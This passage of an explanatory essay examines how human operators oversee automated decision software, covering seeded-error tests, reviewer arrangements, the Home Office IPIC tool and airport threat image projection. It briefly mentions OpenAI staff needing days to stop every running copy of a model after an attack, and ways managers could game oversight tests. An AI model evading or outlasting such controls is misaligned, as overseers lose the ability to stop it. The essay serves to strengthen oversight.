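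The paper also recommends measures including enough time for each review, training on the system's known failures, a second reviewer, regular outside audits, and ways for affected people to report mistakes. It argues mainly from examples and, for most of these measures, gives no figure for how many more errors operators would catch.

### Deciding before seeing the output

If a task isn't urgent, an operator can record her own decision before seeing the software's answer. The answer then can't sway that decision, and she can look again wherever the two disagree. The experiments that Green reviewed support this, as does evidence from Allegheny County, where call workers seem to have avoided many of the software's errors by relying on the calls and records.

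*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment with 199 participants in which some had to decide before they saw the AI's advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs, meant to make people reflect, reduced reliance on wrong advice more than showing the advice with an explanation did. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. An employer who introduces such designs should expect complaints, and should check that staff aren't entering arbitrary answers just to see the software's.

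The larger drawback is that the operator has to do the whole job herself. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which people did this without being asked. Twelve psychologists and computer scientists with experience of marking student work had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system that had graded 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most began by marking every answer and comparing their marks with the system's. They found this slow and frustrating, and one blamed the page layout for sending her back to "old habits of grading exams".

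An office could compromise by hiding the software's output from staff in a random tenth of cases. Suppose a case takes ten minutes to decide unaided and two minutes to review. Reviewing 100 cases takes 200 minutes, and deciding all of them unaided takes 1,000. Deciding ten unaided and reviewing the rest takes 280. Hiding the output in ten cases doesn't protect the people in the other 90, but it keeps staff in practice, much as Bainbridge wanted plant operators to spend part of each shift on manual control. It also shows the office how often staff reach the same decision as the software without seeing its output.

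### What the exam markers wanted instead

The markers in the workshops soon looked for ways to check fewer answers. They proposed concentrating on unusual answers and those given full or zero marks, where they expected the AI to do worst, or on students who had narrowly failed. They also proposed checking whatever was easiest or most fun, though this might miss the serious errors.

The markers' feelings also influenced which errors they wanted to correct. One felt bad about taking away points that a student hadn't earned. Another took satisfaction in saving students from an unfair fail and didn't think extra points hurt anyone. An office that reports a single catch rate could therefore miss that its staff correct harsh mistakes and leave generous ones alone.

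When the groups designed their own screens, they wanted a clear role, insight into how the AI reached its decisions, a meaningful contribution to the result, and contact with other people or with the AI. They drew confidence scores, progress bars, filters for finding important cases, and a "Board of Shame" for sharing students' strangest answers. Faas and colleagues combined these ideas with research on job satisfaction into twelve considerations for designers, such as giving people some variety and letting them choose the order of their work.

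Bored reviewers probably miss more errors, so these are sensible aims. But the workshops recorded what twelve people wanted and did not measure whether the designs would help them catch errors. Some designs might make them miss more. Two groups removed the "accept" button for individual answers and kept only a button to finish the whole task, so that reviewers would stop re-marking everything. An answer nobody had opened would then be accepted just like one somebody had checked. One of the two groups also added a chatbot with a human name, and Faas and colleagues warn that a human-like AI may increase bias.

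### Explanations and confidence scores

Explanations are easy to display, and several laws treat them as part of good oversight, but the evidence that they help is mixed. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. When given a wrong recommendation with a simple explanation, they chose the right treatment significantly less often. But the EDPS also cites a study in which explanations reduced overreliance when the task was difficult, the explanation was simple and people had something to gain from being right.

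An explanation probably helps most when it makes the software's decision quicker to check. If the stated reason for refusing a benefit is that the claimant earned €2,000 last month, a caseworker can look at the payslip. A reason such as "employment history and household factors" gives her nothing specific to look up, but reading it may make her feel that she has checked the decision.

The EDPS also recommends confidence scores, which can direct an operator's attention to doubtful cases. Suppose software makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases and marks 100 cases as uncertain, including 30 of the errors. Staff who concentrate on those 100 cases are checking a group in which 30% of outputs are wrong. The other 20 errors are among the 900 unmarked cases, where only about 2% of outputs are wrong and staff have even less reason to look. A test that uses only doubtful cases would therefore overstate how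 well staff catch errors overall. If the software's confidence is no better than chance, as GPT-5-mini's was on questions about deception, the scores only distract staff.

### Practice with failures, and accountability for accuracy

Telling people that a system makes mistakes seems to help less than letting them experience some. The EDPS cites research in which exposure to failures during training reduced automation bias, and it recommends that training include cases the system got wrong and instructions for handling the most common failures. By contrast, lessons about the two kinds of error helped Skitka's students only with commission errors. A training session costs relatively little, but a caseworker may then see hundreds of correct outputs in a row, so an office would need to repeat the training.

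Skitka's students also made fewer errors when they had to account for their accuracy, but an employer can instead hold staff to account for how much they produce. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and produced debt notices. Staff were supposed to review the notices, but according to the EDPS, performance targets rewarded them for the number they issued, and many didn't review them properly.

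Staff will override too often if their manager punishes only missed errors, and too rarely if the manager punishes only needless overrides. They also consider what their employer wants beyond any formal target. The European Commission's research service tested 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, some of whom received recommendations from an AI system designed to be fair and others from one that was not. The EDPS reports that they were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and that they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. Holding a recruiter to account will not reduce discrimination if she believes her employer prefers the discriminatory result.

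### Second reviewers, lighter caseloads and attention monitoring

A second reviewer can catch what the first one missed, especially if neither sees the other's decision, which the EDPS calls a parallel check. In a sequential check, the second reviewer sees the first decision and confirms or challenges it. This allows more reflection but lets the first opinion influence the second.

An office also has to decide what happens when the two reviewers disagree. Suppose software gets 50 of 1,000 outputs wrong, and each reviewer catches 60% of wrong outputs and needlessly overrides 2% of right ones. If their mistakes are independent, the results are roughly:

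| Arrangement | Wrong outputs missed | Right outputs overridden | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| One reviewer | 20 | 19 | 39 |
| Two reviewers, either can override | 8 | 38 | 46 |
| Two reviewers, both must agree to override | 32 | 0 | 32 |

A hospital looking for brain bleeds should let either reviewer override the system, because a missed bleed is much worse than a second look at a healthy scan. Where a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, requiring both reviewers to agree works better in this example. Both arrangements double the cost of review, and the figures are too optimistic if the two reviewers have the same training and make the same mistakes.

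Lower caseloads address a more basic problem, since nobody can check a file in two seconds. The experiments on complacency suggest that people with fewer competing tasks notice more failures, but they don't show how many more errors an office would catch if it halved its caseload. The extra time required is easier to calculate. If Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each of 300,000 denials, a figure the company disputes, the work took about 100 hours. At two minutes each, it would have taken 10,000 hours. Even with two minutes per file, a doctor might check only whether the software had applied the policy correctly.

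Cameras can detect when a driver looks away from the road, and the car can then sound a warning or slow down. This would have been useful in Tempe, where the operator looked down for long periods and supervisors rarely checked the recordings. Cameras are also harder to fool than steering wheel sensors, which some drivers have defeated with weights. But a camera can't detect whether a driver who is watching the road expects the car to brake on its own, so a manufacturer shouldn't assume that a driver who looks attentive will intervene.

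### How the Home Office's IPIC tool makes rejection harder

An employer can also weaken oversight by making it more work to reject an output than to accept it. The UK Home Office, which runs the immigration system, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend what officials should do next. The campaign group Privacy International reports in *Automating the hostile environment* that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. Privacy International, which obtained this information through freedom-of-information requests, fears that busy officials will rubber-stamp the recommendations.

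The penalty formula for a cautious operator can show how a small chore, such as explaining a rejection, affects decisions. Suppose an official dislikes either kind of mistake as much as 20 minutes of extra work. If she doesn't have to explain rejections, she rejects any recommendation she thinks is more than 50% likely to be wrong. If explaining a rejection takes four minutes, the threshold rises to 60%, because (20 + 4) / (20 + 20) = 0.6. If she also seldom hears about her mistakes and dislikes each one only as much as five minutes of work, the threshold rises to 90%. These figures are invented, but they suggest that having to explain rejections has the most influence on officials who get little feedback.

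The Home Office gave its side in a dispute over the requests. According to the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), published by Britain's information regulator, the Home Office said that:

- there are no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations, and staff are "encouraged to reject" inappropriate ones;
- a person reviews every recommendation before a decision that would affect a migrant;
- accepting a recommendation does not carry it out, because staff must still enter the action in another system;
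- IPIC only recommends which cases staff should prioritize, and does not recommend whether to grant an application or bail.

Privacy International disputes the last point, because training materials mention recommendations about bail conditions and deportations. Officials must enter an accepted action elsewhere, so accepting also takes some work, which fairly answers part of the criticism. But none of these assurances shows how many wrong recommendations officials reject. The Home Office also checks a random sample of its data and rules each year, which may reveal faults in the software but not whether officials notice them.

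The ICO accepted the Home Office's description of the tool when it allowed the Home Office to keep parts of its documents secret, but it was not judging the quality of the officials' reviews. Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* describes a further complaint to the ICO in August 2025 about how the Home Office uses personal data in IPIC and a second tool. Computer Weekly reports that this complaint also accuses the Home Office of using "design nudges" to encourage acceptance.

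Asking officials why they reject recommendations is useful because their answers can help developers find faults. The Home Office could keep this benefit and remove most of the imbalance by also requiring reasons for acceptances, or for a random share of them if explaining every one would only produce stock phrases. It could also allow as much time to change an acceptance as to change a rejection. Where the output would harm someone, lawmakers could make accepting it take more work than rejecting it, as California does by requiring corroborating evidence for an automated dismissal.

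### False weapons in airport luggage

Airports already test whether security screeners notice rare threats during ordinary work. In threat image projection, software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, or shows an image of a whole bag that doesn't exist. The false images appear at unpredictable times, and the screener has to respond as if each threat were real. If she flags the item, the software records a detection and displays a message that the item was false. If she lets the bag through, it displays what she missed. Supervisors can see which types of item she tends to overlook and give her more practice with them.

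The main score is the share of false threats the screener detects. Needless alarms are harder to score, because a harmless bag may contain something that deserves a search. The test also covers only part of the job, since a colleague still has to open the bag and find the weapon. Screeners may also learn to recognize the false images if the software repeats them or inserts them badly.

The EDPS praises this method for keeping screeners alert and giving them immediate feedback, but gives no figures for how much detection improves. The feedback may be as valuable as the score, because a screener could work for years without seeing a real bomb, and a benefits caseworker may never hear about the errors she let through.

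An agency could adapt the method to decision support by placing seeded errors among real cases. It would take a case with a known answer, attach a wrong recommendation, put it in a caseworker's ordinary queue and record what she does. It must make sure that a missed error can't hurt anyone, for example by using closed or invented cases. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands worked in a similar way. Tests of pilots and drivers need a simulator, because making a car's braking fail on a public road would endanger people.

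### How many seeded errors are enough?

Suppose a regulator wants evidence that an operator catches at least 90% of errors. She catches all of 29 seeded errors, chosen so that the result for one doesn't affect the others. If her true catch rate were exactly 90%, the probability of catching all 29 would be

0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

and it would be smaller still if her rate were lower. The regulator can therefore reject a catch rate below 90% at the 5% level, the usual standard in statistics. With 28 errors, the probability would be about 0.052, so 29 is the smallest number that works.

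A stricter standard needs a longer test. An operator must catch 59 errors without a miss to rule out a catch rate below 95%, and 299 to rule out one below 99%. Good operators will also often fail. Someone who catches 95% of errors has only a 23% chance of a perfect score on the 29-error test for a 90% catch rate, so a single miss is weak evidence that she falls below 90%. A regulator could allow one miss if it used 46 seeded errors, which keeps the risk of passing someone with a 90% catch rate under 5%.

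The planted errors have to be different enough for each to count as a separate test. If an agency plants the same misread payslip 29 times, a caseworker who has noticed it once will probably notice it every time. The agency also has to include correct outputs, because a caseworker who rejects everything will catch all 29 errors.

Testing a whole office with 29 errors takes less work than testing each person, but it measures only the average catch rate. In an office of ten people with equal caseloads, nine might catch every error while the tenth approves everything. The office would catch 90% of errors, but people whose cases went to the tenth person would have no protection.

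### What a regulator could require

The right measures depend on what the operator is there to do. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding goals: taking over when the system fails, finding errors while it is running, and working with the system to do better than either would alone. The most important measure is time for the first goal, the catch rate for the second, and total errors for the third, which makes needless overrides as important as catches.

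The EDPS calls for standard measures of human oversight but does not specify them. A regulator could start with five:

| Measure | How to obtain it | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Seeded errors in ordinary work | Results for each serious type of error, with harsh and lenient mistakes separate |
| Needless overrides | Correct outputs with known answers, plus a second review of real overrides | The share of right outputs that staff changed |
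| Time to intervene | Logs or simulator trials | Time from the first sign of the error until the correction takes effect, including the slowest 5% of cases |
| Caseload | Work records | Outputs per person per hour, and other duties during the same hour |
| Working control | Regular drills | Whether an override actually changes the result or stops every running copy |

The last measure is easy to neglect. A caseworker might correct a refused claim on her screen while the payment system keeps using the old decision. OpenAI's staff needed days to find and stop every version of the model behind the Hugging Face attack. A drill can reveal such problems before anyone needs the control, without judging the operator's skill.

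A regulator could require each organization to choose its own pass mark before testing, justify it by the harm an uncaught error would cause, and publish the result. Catching 50% of errors might be enough for a music service, but it would be too low for a hospital looking for brain bleeds.

### Objections to testing operators

A manager could game these tests by planting obvious errors, assigning extra staff during the test, or repeating it until the office passed. An operator with a true catch rate of 90% has about a 5% chance of passing the 29-error test on a single attempt, but about a 38% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. An outside auditor should therefore choose the errors, spread them over ordinary weeks and count every attempt. The EDPS describes a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux to build distrust into oversight through measures such as rotating auditors and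 publishing test results. Rotation would make it harder for an auditor to become too friendly with the office.

The tests also cost money. Reviewing 29 cases at ten minutes each takes an operator just under five hours, but preparing realistic cases costs more, especially if specialists have to agree on the right answers. A regulator could share a bank of cases among similar organizations, but would have to replace the cases regularly so that staff couldn't learn them.

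Staff may reasonably object to secret tests. Their employer could use a low score as an excuse to dismiss someone, or raise caseloads because everyone passed. Staff should know that the agency plants errors, though not when, and should learn their own results. An employer could use individual scores only for training and give the regulator only each department's results, which would also respect the limits on sharing override data in bills such as S. 2997. But limiting individual scores to training makes it harder to deal with someone who still approves everything afterwards. In a job where missed errors can kill people, an employer needs some way to move that person to other work.

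The most serious objection is that seeded errors may not resemble real ones. Designers can plant only errors they have imagined or found in records such as past appeals, which omit errors nobody noticed. Seeding also makes errors more common, so operators will probably watch more closely. If a system is wrong once in 1,000 outputs and an agency adds ten seeded errors per 1,000, the operator sees about eleven times as many errors as before. An agency that tests for only one month a year will therefore overestimate how well its staff catch errors in the other eleven months. Airports avoid this problem by making the false images a permanent part of the job.

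To check whether the seeded errors are realistic, an agency can have specialists review a random sample of the outputs that staff accepted. This is slow when errors are rare. In Office A, from the earlier comparison of benefits offices, only 10 of the 960 accepted outputs were wrong, so a sample of 300 would contain about three errors. The EDPS notes that such reviews also come too late for people already harmed, and it recommends more checks where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. The agency should still sample some outputs that look safe, because otherwise it will miss errors that neither the software nor its staff suspected.

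### When to change the system instead

Sometimes the tests will show that operators can't provide the protection that a law requires of them. Suppose software makes a dangerous error in one of every 100 cases, and a regulator will tolerate only one uncaught error in 10,000 cases. Operators would have to catch 99% of the errors, a far higher share than they caught in most of the experiments and records described earlier. To prove they could, they would have to catch 299 seeded errors without missing one. The provider would do better to reduce the software's errors or limit its use to cases where it is more reliable.

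Redesign is also safer when harm develops faster than a person can respond, as it did with MCAS and at Knight Capital. For example, a company can block an AI agent from deleting shared files. Where a delay does little harm, the designer can make the system wait for a person's review. Withholding a benefit payment past its due date could leave someone without food, but continuing to pay while a caseworker checks the file usually costs the agency little.

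Some systems can pass the cases they handle badly to a person. The EDPS gives the example of welfare software that hands a case to a caseworker, with an alert, when a claimant's income records conflict with their declared income. The caseworker then makes the decision herself and doesn't have to detect a mistake that the software didn't flag. This works only for problems that the designers anticipated, so the agency still needs to test the cases that the software doesn't hand over.

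Other faults, such as bias against women, may not show in individual cases, so an employer should compare results across all applicants and suspend or repair the software if it finds an unjustified difference. The EDPS would ban some uses, such as software that is supposed to read applicants' emotions. If the software can't measure what it is supposed to, an operator who overrides it has no valid result to put in its place.

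The EDPS, like Green, wants public evaluation and approval before an organization uses a controversial system. Seeded errors could provide part of the evidence, since an agency can test staff with them on closed cases before the software affects anyone. If staff catch too few, the agency can change the software, the screen or the caseload and test again, or decide not to use the system for that decision.
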